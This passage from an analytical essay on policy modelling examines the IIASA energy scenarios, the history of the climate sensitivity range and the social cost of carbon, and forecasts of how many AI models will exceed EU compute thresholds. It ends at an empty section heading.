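Keepin had therefore overstated his case, but the re-run supports his main point. With a modest change in costs and the smaller increase in coal, nuclear output in 2030 fell by two-thirds and breeder output by almost 90 per cent. Häfele and Rogner correctly stressed that nuclear output would still be well above its 1980 level of 42 gigawatts, but this is a weak defence of a call for large-scale use of breeders.

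The two sides disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Both accepted that the outputs followed the limits, and Häfele and Rogner even wrote that modellers already knew about the "flip-flop" nature of linear programmes, in which the slightest cost advantage can reverse the result. Keepin's description of the scenarios as opinion is too harsh if specialists spent years on the inputs. But he found that the report gave little evidence for those inputs and called some of them "guesstimates", so readers could not separate the research from the guesswork. Assumptions can be consistent with each other and still be false, and a model that reproduces a limit adds no evidence that the limit is right. The claim of robustness therefore depends entirely on the research behind the inputs.

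The modellers also thought the real dispute was the old one between "hard" energy paths, based on large power stations, and "soft" ones, based on conservation and small local sources. They refused to tell people living on 0.2 kilowatts each that they could never expect more than 0.6, when North Americans used 10. That is a serious argument for planning a large energy supply, but it does not show which technologies should provide it. Keepin had declined to take sides on energy policy, and his comparison of inputs with outputs does not depend on taking a side.

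### The scenarios against later evidence

Schrattenholzer (1992), a member of the original team, checked the projections in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992*. World energy use up to 1990 had stayed close to the Low scenario. For 2000 to 2020, he could only compare the scenarios with newer projections, collected in a poll of energy analysts. The Low scenario's totals were within the poll's range, while the High scenario's figure for the industrial democracies in 2020 was 57 per cent above the poll's median.

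The Low scenario's largest error was in nuclear power. Its nuclear projection was reasonably accurate during the 1980s, but its figure for 2020 was at least three times the poll's median. A warning had come from a simpler IIASA method, which extrapolated each fuel's market share and showed that nuclear power had been growing faster than any earlier energy source.

The good match on total energy is little evidence for or against Keepin's criticism, because he had not tested the demand projections. The nuclear error is in the part of the study he had found fragile, but it does not prove that he had identified the cause. The team had fixed most of its assumptions between 1976 and 1979, before it could take account of the accident at Three Mile Island, and Chernobyl followed in 1986. A sensitivity analysis could not have predicted either accident, but it could have shown governments that a moderate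 rise in nuclear costs would undermine the projected expansion.

Schrattenholzer also recalled that the designers had wanted a 50 per cent chance that actual energy demand would fall between the two scenarios. This weakens the defence that the scenarios were never forecasts, because a range with a stated probability is a forecast, and outsiders can test it against actual demand.

### Grading the numbers and auditing the model

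Four decades later, *Unpacking the modeling process for energy policy making* (Lo Piano, Lőrincz and colleagues, 2023) used the IIASA study to illustrate how modelling can create too much certainty about some policies and close off others too early. It recommends several checks, including NUSAP and sensitivity auditing.

NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree, attaches a description of quality to each number. For the IIASA cost of breeder electricity, the numeral is 143 and the unit is 1975 dollars per kilowatt-year. The spread is the range of plausible values, but the study used a single cost estimate for each technology throughout the fifty years. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the figure is. The pedigree is a grade for how people arrived at it, from careful measurement down to a guess. The report describes some of its inputs as "rough average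 (sometimes consensus) estimates", which would earn a low grade. A reader who saw that grade beside a cost difference of 2 per cent would have had good reason to doubt the result.

Sensitivity auditing goes beyond sensitivity analysis by also examining how the modellers framed the question, what they left out and who had an interest in the answer. An auditor of the IIASA projections might begin with pollution, because the scenarios relied heavily on coal, yet the team ran MESSAGE without using its option to limit emissions. The auditor would also note that a German nuclear research centre and Britain's National Coal Board were among the organisations that supported or cooperated with the study. Such links do not prove bias, and critics of a model can have interests too.

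Lo Piano and colleagues illustrate the methods with three other cases, including a model behind UK energy policy. No one can know whether a low grade would have changed how governments treated the IIASA study. NUSAP grades are themselves judgements, so they can reveal weak evidence but not strengthen it.

### How energy models and policy shape each other

Governments and industries also influence the models. Aykut, in *Reassembling Energy Policy*, traced this influence in France and Germany from the end of the Second World War to the late 1980s, using archives, documents and 30 interviews with modellers and users of their results. In France, officials, companies and unions met in the state planning bureau to discuss forecasts. EDF, the state electricity monopoly, forecast electricity demand, and its forecasts helped unite politicians and industry in 1974 behind a faster programme of nuclear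 reactors, which EDF would build and run.

In West Germany, forecasts of an "energy gap" supported the federal government's claim to a larger role in energy policy after the 1973 oil shock. During the 1970s and 1980s, civil society groups in both countries built their own models, with more emphasis on energy demand and renewable sources. These models helped form new political alliances and put options on the agenda that the older forecasts had neglected.

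Aykut's history cannot separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the oil shock, which gave France a strong reason to want nuclear power anyway. But it shows that a forecast's influence depends on who helps make it and who uses it. Competing models can be a useful check because their builders have a motive to examine each other's assumptions.

### Applying the case to other fields

The IIASA case is a poor guide to how often large models fail in this way. It became well known because its critics worked inside the institute and could obtain the input data and printouts, and a model that passed the same tests would have attracted less attention. Because it concerns a single study, it also cannot show what happens when successive bodies reaffirm a number for decades, as they have with climate sensitivity. The case supplies two tests that work in any field: comparing a model's main outputs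 directly with its inputs, and changing the inputs relative to one another instead of all together.

Forecasts of how many AI models will exceed a compute threshold should do better on the second test in one respect. A linear programme can switch from one technology to another because of a 2 per cent cost difference, whereas an extrapolation changes gradually as its inputs change. A 2 per cent error in the factor by which training compute grows each year changes the projected compute by only about 10 per cent after five years. But the number of models above the threshold can still jump suddenly. If many developers train models with almost exactly 10^25 operations, a 10 per cent error in the compute estimates could move many of those models across the threshold at once.

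## Two long histories: climate sensitivity and the social cost of carbon

Two numbers in climate policy have much longer histories than the IIASA scenarios. Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average surface temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. An expert panel put it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1979, and another gave the same range in 2013. The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Since 2010, US governments have recalculated it, cut it, restored it and abandoned it. Climate sensitivity is an input to the social cost of carbon, so new evidence about warming should eventually change the dollar figure.

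### The Charney range

In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could rely on predictions of warming from carbon dioxide. Nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days that July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, relied mainly on five computer simulations of the atmosphere, three by Syukuro Manabe's group and two by James Hansen's. Only one of the five had appeared in print, and the panel knew of two others only through personal communication.

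Manabe's simulations gave 2 to 3 °C of warming, and Hansen's gave 3.5 and 3.9 °C. The panel thought that Manabe's models tended to understate some effects that amplify warming, such as the loss of reflective snow and ice, and that Hansen's overstated them. It therefore took 2 °C as the lower bound and 3.5 °C, from the more realistic of Hansen's simulations, as the upper bound. It then added a margin for error of only 0.5 °C at the bottom, because it had found no strong effect that would reduce the warming, and 1 °C at the top, because of uncertainty about high clouds. The resulting range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with a most probable value near 3 °C.

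The arithmetic is simple, but both margins are judgements, and the panel called its bounds "at best informed guesses". It also described the 1.5 °C on either side of the central value as a "probable error". In statistics, that term means there is an even chance that the true value lies inside the range, but the panel did not say in its summary whether it meant this.

### Forty years of re-endorsement

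In 1982 a second National Academies panel re-examined the Charney report in light of later research and kept its range. The National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983) then reprinted excerpts from both reports. From 1990 the main assessments came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research every five to eight years.

| Assessment | Range (°C) | Best estimate (°C) | Stated meaning of the range |
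|---|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 | Near 3 | "Probable error", with no percentage |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 2.5 | No probability |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 2.5 | No probability |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5 | None | "Likely" |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5 | About 3 | "Likely" |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 | None | "Likely" |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4 | 3 | "Likely" |

The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least about two in three. In 2013 it moved the lower bound of its likely range for climate sensitivity back to 1.5 °C because some studies of observed warming pointed to low values. It gave no best estimate because different kinds of evidence disagreed.

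The 2021 assessment halved the width of the range by combining several kinds of evidence, including the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. It did not use the spread of results from the newest climate models as a separate line of evidence, although Charney's panel had relied mainly on models.

### Anchor or evidence

*Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), by van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven, Shackley and Brian Wynne, the critic of the IIASA models' authority, gives the sociological explanation for the range's long stability. It argues that the range had become an anchor. Climate science changed greatly in two decades, and scientists fitted the new knowledge to the old numbers by changing what the numbers meant. A constant range also helped groups with different needs work together. A climate modeller could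 compare a new model with it and an economist could use it as an input, without agreeing on exactly what it represented. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* calls the range a particularly stable example of a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that several groups share but understand differently.

The assessments contain good evidence for this account. Between 1979 and 1990 the best estimate fell from 3 to 2.5 °C, but the range did not change. The simulations available in 1990 gave values from 1.9 to 5.2 °C, yet the IPCC kept 4.5 °C as its upper bound. It had a scientific reason to discount the extremes, because both came from one British model with different treatments of clouds. But the range was no longer derived the way Charney's panel had derived it, and the matching numbers hid the change.

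The IPCC also had institutional reasons for caution. Hulme notes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that people see the panel's authority as depending on its ability to communicate a scientific consensus. Van der Sluijs and his co-authors (2010) later complained that this approach gave too little exposure to scientific and political dissent. A wide range may be easier to agree on than a narrow one, and admitting uncertainty need not weaken scientists' authority. Shackley and Wynne found in *Representing uncertainty in global climate change science and policy* that the relationship between uncertainty and authority was "not simply an inverse one".

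The competing explanation is that the range lasted because the evidence kept supporting it. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: Perspectives on a Scientific Assessment* finds many of the Charney report's conclusions still valid after thirty more years of research, and examines why the report was so prescient. The best support for this view is the 2021 assessment, which used evidence that mostly did not exist in 1979 and arrived at the same central value of 3 °C and a range entirely inside the old one.

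Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the estimate. Later evidence supports the central value, which would be surprising if scientists had kept it only out of convenience. The ends of the range have been tested less thoroughly. A range three degrees wide is hard to contradict, and each assessment team knew the earlier answer before it began, so seven assessments amount to far fewer than seven independent tests. The IPCC did move the lower bound in 2007. Anchoring therefore explains the exact repetition before 2001 better than it explains the later history, which van der Sluijs and his co-authors could not have known in 1998.

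### From a tonne of carbon to a dollar figure

To estimate the social cost of carbon, economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, the second time with slightly higher emissions in one year. The extra carbon dioxide raises temperatures slightly for centuries, by an amount that depends on climate sensitivity. Damage functions then convert the additional warming into economic losses. The Energy Department's list of these losses, quoted in ELAW's case summary *Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States Department of Energy* (2016), includes lower farm output, harm to health, flood damage and the loss of ecosystem services. The modellers divide the difference in losses between the two runs by the number of extra tonnes.

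Most of the losses occur far in the future, so the modellers convert them to present values with a discount rate. A loss of D dollars after t years, at a discount rate of r, has a present value of D / (1 + r)^t. Suppose that one extra tonne caused only three losses, of $40, $80 and $160:

| Loss | Present value at 2% | Present value at 3% | Present value at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 after 25 years | $24.38 | $19.10 | $7.37 |
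| $80 after 50 years | $29.72 | $18.25 | $2.72 |
| $160 after 100 years | $22.09 | $8.33 | $0.18 |
| Social cost of the tonne | $76.19 | $45.68 | $10.27 |

The climate and the damage are the same in every column, but the total at a discount rate of 2 per cent is more than seven times the total at 7 per cent. Economists can base the rate on market interest rates, which are evidence of a kind, or on an ethical view of what people owe to later generations, but they cannot use climate measurements to decide between the two.

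### The official values

US agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). That year, in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA*, a federal appeals court faulted the traffic-safety agency for giving carbon reductions no value when it set fuel-economy rules. At first each agency chose its own figure. The Obama administration then formed an interagency working group, which published a common set of values in 2010.

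| Year | Value of a tonne emitted in 2020 | Discount rate | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $26 (2007 dollars) | 3% | First common estimate, from three models |
| 2013 | $43 (2007 dollars) | 3% | Newer versions of the same models |
| 2016 | $42 (2007 dollars) | 3% | Small technical corrections |
| 2017 to 2020 | About $1 to $7 | 7% and 3% | Damage inside the United States only |
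| 2021 | $51 (2020 dollars) | 3% | The 2016 value, adjusted for inflation |
| 2023 | $190 (2020 dollars) | 2% | New models and a lower discount rate |
| 2025 | None | None | A White House instruction to stop using a common value |

In its 2013 update, the working group kept its discount rates and its assumptions about climate sensitivity, population and growth. Its estimate of the social cost of carbon rose by about two-thirds because the model builders had changed their models.

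### Judicial review in Zero Zone

In 2014 the Energy Department set efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. The law required the standards to be "economically justified", and the department counted avoided climate damage among their benefits. Zero Zone, a small manufacturer, and two trade associations asked a federal appeals court in Chicago to overturn the standards. *Court Backs Obama's Climate Change Accounting* (Cama, 2016) gave the official social cost of carbon at the time of the ruling as $36 a tonne, which was the figure for emissions in 2015.

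In *Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States Department of Energy*, the court considered whether the department had acted arbitrarily, a much easier test to pass than whether its number was accurate. The judges first held that a statute requiring the department to consider the national need for energy conservation also allowed it to count environmental benefits. They then considered three complaints from the US Chamber of Commerce, which argued that the government had not disclosed who had worked on the estimate, that nobody had peer-reviewed the inputs to the models, and that the damage functions were arbitrary.

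The department had responded by acknowledging limitations and citing supportive letters, a 2010 report on the discount rates and federal guidance on peer review. The judges conceded that it had not answered each point but held that a reply to the Chamber's general concerns was enough. They also accepted the department's comparison of global benefits with national costs, because carbon released in the United States affects the climate everywhere and the manufacturers had identified no global costs that it should have counted.

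The ruling therefore established that an agency could lawfully rely on the number. It is weak evidence that the number was right, because the judges did not examine how the modellers had built the damage functions, the most serious of the three complaints. The law firm Foley Hoag described the opinion as largely a 68-page recital of Chevron deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, but judges still review agencies' technical predictions leniently.

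Courts did not uphold every estimate, even under lenient review. In *California v. Bernhardt* (2020), which cites the opinion in *Zero Zone, Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Energy* (Ripple, 2016), a federal district court struck down the first Trump administration's repeal of limits on methane waste, partly because the administration had counted only damage inside the United States. In February 2022 a district judge in Louisiana barred the Biden administration from using its estimate of the social cost of carbon. An appeals court lifted the ban, and the Supreme Court declined to restore it, as the Environmental Defense Fund's *Supreme Court Will Not Reimpose Ban on the Use of Best Available Science* reported. Neither of these higher courts decided whether the estimate was sound.

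### The National Academies review and the 2023 estimate

Before the Zero Zone ruling, the working group had asked the National Academies to review its methods. The group had taken its assumptions about climate sensitivity from the IPCC's 2007 range, and in 2013 the IPCC lowered one end of that range. The group first asked whether this change alone justified an update. In early 2016 the Academies' committee advised against one, because sensitivity was only one of several inputs that needed work. This was a re-endorsement with published reasons, and it did not commit anyone to keeping the number permanently.

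The committee's main report followed in January 2017 and recommended splitting the calculation into four modules (population and economic growth, climate, damage, and discounting) so that specialists could examine and replace each one separately. It also recommended an update about every five years. The Environmental Defense Fund's *New Report Recommends Steps to Build on and Further Strengthen the Social Cost of Carbon* praised the existing estimate as the product of "a rigorous and transparent process". That is a fair description of the process, but the committee did not endorse the estimate itself by recommending that all four parts of the calculation be rebuilt.

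President Trump disbanded the working group two months later, before it could act on the advice. President Biden revived it in 2021, and it reissued the 2016 value, adjusted for inflation, as an interim measure. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) carried out the main recommendations in its 2023 estimate, which used the four modules, including a climate module that reflected the IPCC's 2021 evidence. The estimate went through public comment and outside peer review.

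The headline estimate rose from $51 to $190, partly because the discount rate changed. At 2.5 per cent, a rate included in both sets of estimates, better data and models raised the figure from $76 to $120, an increase of 58 per cent. Lowering the rate to 2 per cent raised it further, to $190. The EPA had evidence for a lower rate, because market interest rates had fallen since the government adopted 3 per cent in 2003. But critics could accept all the new climate science and still reject the $190 by disputing the discount rate.

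### Withdrawal in 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump disbanded the working group again. In May the White House told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions except where a statute plainly required it. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that the guidance revoked the $190 figure. Jeffrey Bossert Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, wrote the guidance. A decade earlier he had represented Zero Zone and, with two colleagues, written the *Reply Brief of Petitioners Zero Zone, Inc* (2015).

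Jeffrey Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, expected agencies to need a social cost of carbon in "few to none" of their decisions. He listed eight uncertainties, including future population, economic growth, technology and the discount rate, and argued that comparing uncertain dollar figures with firmer costs would mislead the public. If an appeals court held that a statute required the calculation, agencies were to consult the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to follow a court's reasoning in other cases.

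Most of these uncertainties are real. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, reported that reasonable changes to the assumptions greatly reduced the estimates, and concluded that governments should not use them. Resources for the Future, a research institute that helped build one of the models Heritage tested, objected in *When Put to the Test, Higher Social Cost of Carbon Stands Firm* that Heritage was using uncertainty to justify a value of exactly zero. The institute was defending its own model, but its objection is sound. A sensitivity analysis that produces a wide range of values is a reason to publish the range, and zero is itself an estimate that needs evidence.

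The EPA then extended the argument to ordinary air pollution. In January 2026, Hirji reported in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits in setting air pollution rules* that the agency had stopped assigning a dollar value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it still counted the costs to industry. An EPA spokeswoman said the agency would continue to consider the health effects. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under Biden, replied that the agency could express its uncertainty by publishing a range, as it had done before.

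In February 2026 the EPA repealed its endangerment finding, the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. It estimated that ending the vehicle standards would save Americans money, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the cost at more than $700 billion over about 25 years. According to Zycher's *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (2026), the administration announced in late October that it would also rescind the 2024 rule limiting methane leaks from oil and gas production. The EPA had published its $190 estimate of the social cost of carbon in its analysis for that rule.

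### Who could reopen each number

No single government could change the IPCC's climate sensitivity range. Governments nominate the authors and approve the summaries together, and a new group of scientists can revise the range in the next assessment. Trump withdrew the United States from the IPCC in January 2026, but the 2021 range still stands. The social cost of carbon had a more formal procedure, with named models, published inputs and outside review. This made the number easier to check but did not protect it from removal, and two executive orders were enough to dissolve the group in charge of it.

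The two histories also differ in how much each decision relied on recalculation. The working group and the EPA ran new model calculations in 2010, 2013 and 2023, and outsiders could trace each increase to particular changes. In 2021 the group re-endorsed an old value without a new calculation, but called it interim. The IPCC reviewed new research every time and explained its conclusions, but until 2021 it had no systematic method for combining the evidence into a range, so readers of the 1995 and 2001 assessments could not tell how much of the agreement with Charney came from new evidence and how much from deference to the old figure.

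The timing of the changes shows fairly well which were driven by evidence and which by politics. The revisions of 2013 and 2023 came in the middle of a presidency and followed new models. Those of 2017, 2021 and 2025 came within months of a change of party, and none used new estimates of climate damage. A new government may legitimately change the discount rate or count only domestic damage, because both are partly value judgements, as is the choice of how many developers an AI threshold should cover. The modular design that the National Academies recommended would let a government change such choices openly without altering the estimates of warming and damage.

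## Projection models of how many AI models will cross a threshold

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning published a forecast of how many AI models will exceed a compute threshold, and Epoch AI published its own on 30 May. Both forecasts consist of separate estimates that a reader can inspect and replace one at a time, much like the modules that the National Academies recommended for the social cost of carbon. Kumar and Manning start with the compute available to the whole AI industry and work down to individual models, while Epoch AI starts with the money spent on the largest training run.

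### Dividing up the industry's compute

Kumar and Manning's calculation has five steps:

1. Project total AI compute for each year to 2028.
2. Split it between training and other uses, such as answering users' requests.
3. Set the size of the largest training run as a share of the total.
4. Spread the remaining training compute over smaller runs, using a power law.
5. Count the models above each threshold.

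The fourth step matters because the same total could pay for a few enormous runs or for thousands of small ones. The power law describes the split with one number, the exponent k. If M is the compute of the year's largest run, the share of all training compute that goes to runs of size m or smaller is:

(m / M)^k

Runs below a tenth of the largest therefore receive (1/10)^k, or 10^(−k), of the compute. Runs in the top order of magnitude receive the rest, 1 − 10^(−k), which is 90 per cent at k = 1 and 68 per cent at k = 0.5. A lower exponent means that more compute goes to small and medium-sized models. Kumar and Manning's total for 2023 was 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, which the two exponents would divide as follows:

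| Size of run | Compute at k = 1 | Compute at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest | 1.2 × 10^26 (90%) | 9.2 × 10^25 (68%) |
| 10 to 100 times smaller | 1.2 × 10^25 (9%) | 2.9 × 10^25 (22%) |
| More than 100 times smaller | 1.35 × 10^24 (1%) | 1.35 × 10^25 (10%) |

Dividing the compute at each size by the size of a run gives the number of models. If k = 1 and runs are spread smoothly across sizes, the number above a threshold T in one year is:

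(1 / s) × ln(M / T)

Here s is the largest run's share of training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the largest run of 2023 used 15 per cent of the total, or 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the estimate for GPT-4. About 15 runs would then be in the top order of magnitude, and nearly five of them would exceed 10^25 FLOP. The formula simplifies Kumar and Manning's method, but it makes the effect of each assumption easier to see.

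The exponent k affects the count more when the threshold is further below the frontier. With the same largest run, lowering k from 1 to 0.5 reduces the number of models in the top order of magnitude only from 15 to 14. When the largest run is a thousand times the threshold, the same change raises the count from 46 models a year to 204. A fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier every year, so an error in k that makes little difference in 2025 could greatly distort the count a few years later.

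### Choosing a growth rate

For the growth of compute, Kumar and Manning combined two rates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year, and gave the lower one three times as much weight:

0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 = 4.1

The weights are a judgement about how far to trust each rate, and another modeller could defend equal weights, which would give 4.9. Over five years, compute grows about 450-fold at the lower rate, 1,160-fold at the combined rate and 9,900-fold at the higher rate. The number of new models above the threshold varies much less between rates, because at k = 1 it depends on the logarithm of the largest run's compute. Starting from the 2023 example, the simplified formula gives about 30, 36 and 51 new models above 10^26 in 2028 at the three rates.

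The lower rate comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, limited by shortages of advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and that the leading AI company's share of that stock would grow about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives the growth rate of the leading company's compute, about 3.4-fold a year. Applying this rate to the whole industry assumes that the rest of the industry's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If total compute grew only 2.25-fold a year, the simplified formula would give about 16 new models above 10^26 in 2028 instead of 36.

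A high growth rate looked reasonable in April 2025, given recent history. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a later scenario project about Europe's position in AI, puts the historical growth of global AI compute at 3.4-fold and current growth at about 2.2-fold. It projects that growth will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, as chipmakers run short of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports a similar slowdown, with the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing roughly sixfold in 2023 but about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

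The estimate that 40 per cent of compute goes to training also comes from Dean. It is his figure for OpenAI in 2024, and he called the section containing it "a best guess not an informed forecast". Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and companies that mainly run recommendation systems or rent out chips may devote far less of their compute to training.

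The 40 per cent also excludes synthetic data, to which Dean assigned another 20 per cent of OpenAI's compute. The EU counts that computation too, so the legally relevant share could be up to 60 per cent. But Dean expected the share for training runs to fall to 20 per cent by the end of 2027, as the leading company moved compute into research experiments. A similar shift across the industry would reduce the number of large models even if total compute grew as projected.

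### Counts to 2028 and a moving threshold

Kumar and Manning forecast that 165 models (median) will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. Raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would therefore roughly halve the number of models above it at that date.

They also found that the counts grow "superlinearly, but subexponentially", or faster than a straight line but slower than growth by a constant percentage each year. The simplified formula helps to explain why. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year and takes 15 per cent of training compute, each year brings about nine more new models above a fixed threshold than the year before. The yearly number of new models rises in a straight line, so the running total curves upwards but does not grow exponentially.

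A frontier-connected threshold moves with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning modelled one that covers every model within one order of magnitude of the largest run, and their median forecast was 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. The forecast is stable because the largest run is always 10 times the threshold, so the amount of total compute drops out of the formula. The count depends only on the largest run's share of total compute. If that share is 15 per cent, the count is 2.3 / 0.15, or about 15.

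The number of models the threshold covers each year will therefore stay steady only if the largest run keeps taking the same share of training compute. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, twice the recent growth rate of chip sales. Companies can sustain that gap for a while by moving chips from other uses to training, but eventually the largest runs would take a growing share of training compute. If the largest run's share doubled to 30 per cent, the threshold would cover about eight models a year.

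In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This would keep the caseload roughly steady. But they also listed drawbacks of tying a threshold to the frontier. Developers could not be sure where the threshold would be when they planned a training run, and leading laboratories might time their announcements to influence it. The threshold would also not account for better training methods.

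The last drawback could appear quickly. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of its compute rises tenfold in about 17 months. A new model could then fall below the threshold even if it matched the world's largest model from a year and a half earlier in both capability and training compute.

### Epoch AI's six inputs

Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest training run from the cost of the computing cluster, its performance per dollar, and the length of the run. Its figures for the start of 2025 put the cluster at about $3 billion and an H100 chip, with its share of servers and networking, at $24,000 to $48,000. At the midpoint of $36,000, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. If each performs 495 trillion useful operations per second, half its rated speed, a 100-day run uses 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's database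 was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

All three inputs grow in later years. Performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, and the median length of the largest run increases by about 13 per cent a year at first. Investment grows fastest, and Epoch AI varies it between scenarios.

The other three inputs determine how many smaller models there are. The first is the number of notable models that developers publish each year. The second is the historical distribution of compute. Epoch AI expresses the compute of each model from 2010 to 2024 as a fraction of the largest run's. The third is the number of models near the frontier, defined as those with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Epoch AI reshapes the historical distribution to contain that number of near-frontier models, without changing the total. It then draws a random sample from the reshaped distribution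 and counts the models above each threshold.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

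Each scenario has an 80 per cent interval that covers uncertainty in chip performance, the length of training runs and the distribution of compute, but the scenarios have no assigned probabilities. Epoch AI described the conservative scenario as a plausible combination of inputs that would produce the lowest counts, but not necessarily a likely one. A regulator therefore cannot treat 61 to 528 as an interval with a stated probability of containing the outcome.

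A regulator could use Epoch AI's results for higher thresholds to estimate how much time raising the threshold would gain. In the median scenario, models above 10^27 appear about a year later than those above 10^26, but more than 100 models exceed 10^27 by 2030. Models above 10^28 first appear in 2028 in the median scenario, 2027 in the aggressive one and 2029 in the conservative one.

### Judgement in the scenarios

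The projected number of notable models depends heavily on the modeller's choice of growth curve. Epoch AI compared a straight line with exponential growth using the Bayesian information criterion, a standard measure of fit on which lower scores are better. The straight line fit better for 2010 to 2024 (59 against 71), but exponential growth fit better for 2000 to 2024 (112 against 124). Epoch AI used exponential growth in its median scenario, partly because the number of AI publications has grown exponentially, and the straight line in its conservative one. This choice accounts for the difference between the 162 notable models a year projected for 2030 in the median scenario and the 68 in the conservative one.

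On 24 March 2025, Epoch AI also asked 13 staff members to estimate the investment in the largest run in 2028 and the number of models near the frontier in 2027, giving a median and 10th and 90th percentiles for each. The scenarios roughly match the average answers. This agreement is weak support for the scenarios, because Epoch AI used the poll to help choose them, and colleagues who work with the same data are likely to share the same assumptions.

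An older staff forecast had a more direct effect. In July 2024, the staff's 90th-percentile estimates averaged 25 models above 10^26 by 2026. In the aggressive scenario, Epoch AI set the share of notable models near the frontier at 18 per cent, mainly to match that estimate.

Epoch AI checked its preliminary scenarios against outside evidence on electricity demand. It added up the compute of every model in each scenario and calculated how much power the chips would need. The median and aggressive scenarios needed too much in 2030, so it made their largest clusters cheaper. It halved the aggressive scenario's figure of $2 trillion and lowered the median scenario's to $200 billion. After the cuts, training would need about 50 gigawatts in the median scenario, half of what Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to use in 2030. The aggressive scenario would still need 700 gigawatts, about the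 highest published estimate of total demand, with almost all of it going to training. Epoch AI called this "plausible but unlikely".

The final median investment of $200 billion is also below the trend it is supposed to continue. Epoch AI says that investment has roughly tripled each year and that the scenario extends this trend to 2030. Tripling $3 billion every year from the start of 2025 gives more than $700 billion after five years, while reaching $200 billion requires growth of only about 2.3-fold a year. Combined with the other two inputs, this slower growth implies that training compute grows about 3.4-fold a year, well below the 4.6-fold in Epoch AI's description of the scenario.

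An official from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology supported the project, which may have made the forecast more relevant to regulators. His involvement is not evidence that the numbers are accurate, and Epoch AI did not say that the department had endorsed them.

### Which inputs move the count

In its sensitivity analysis, Epoch AI changed one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value and recorded the effect on the number of models above 10^26. In the early years, the number of models near the frontier matters most, because only those models are large enough to cross the threshold. By 2030 this number hardly matters, because the frontier has moved far beyond 10^26 and the threshold is close to the size of an average notable model.

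The total number of notable models becomes more important as this happens, while the distribution of compute matters throughout. Investment matters less than either, even though its 2030 scenarios differ 33-fold. Chip performance and the length of training runs have little effect.

The power check therefore improved an input that only moderately affects the headline forecast. Halving the cost of the largest cluster makes every model in the projection smaller, but by 2030 many are so far above 10^26 that they still count. Better evidence on how many medium-sized models developers will train would narrow the 2030 forecast more. For a forecast one or two years ahead, a regulator would learn more from finding out how many companies are building clusters nearly as large as the largest.

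The analysis changes inputs one at a time, so it cannot show what happens when they move together, as Epoch AI acknowledges some probably do. For example, heavy investment might speed up chip improvements, and developers might then choose shorter runs so that their hardware does not become outdated. The scenarios change three inputs at once, but Epoch AI chose the combinations by hand.

### Comparing the two forecasts

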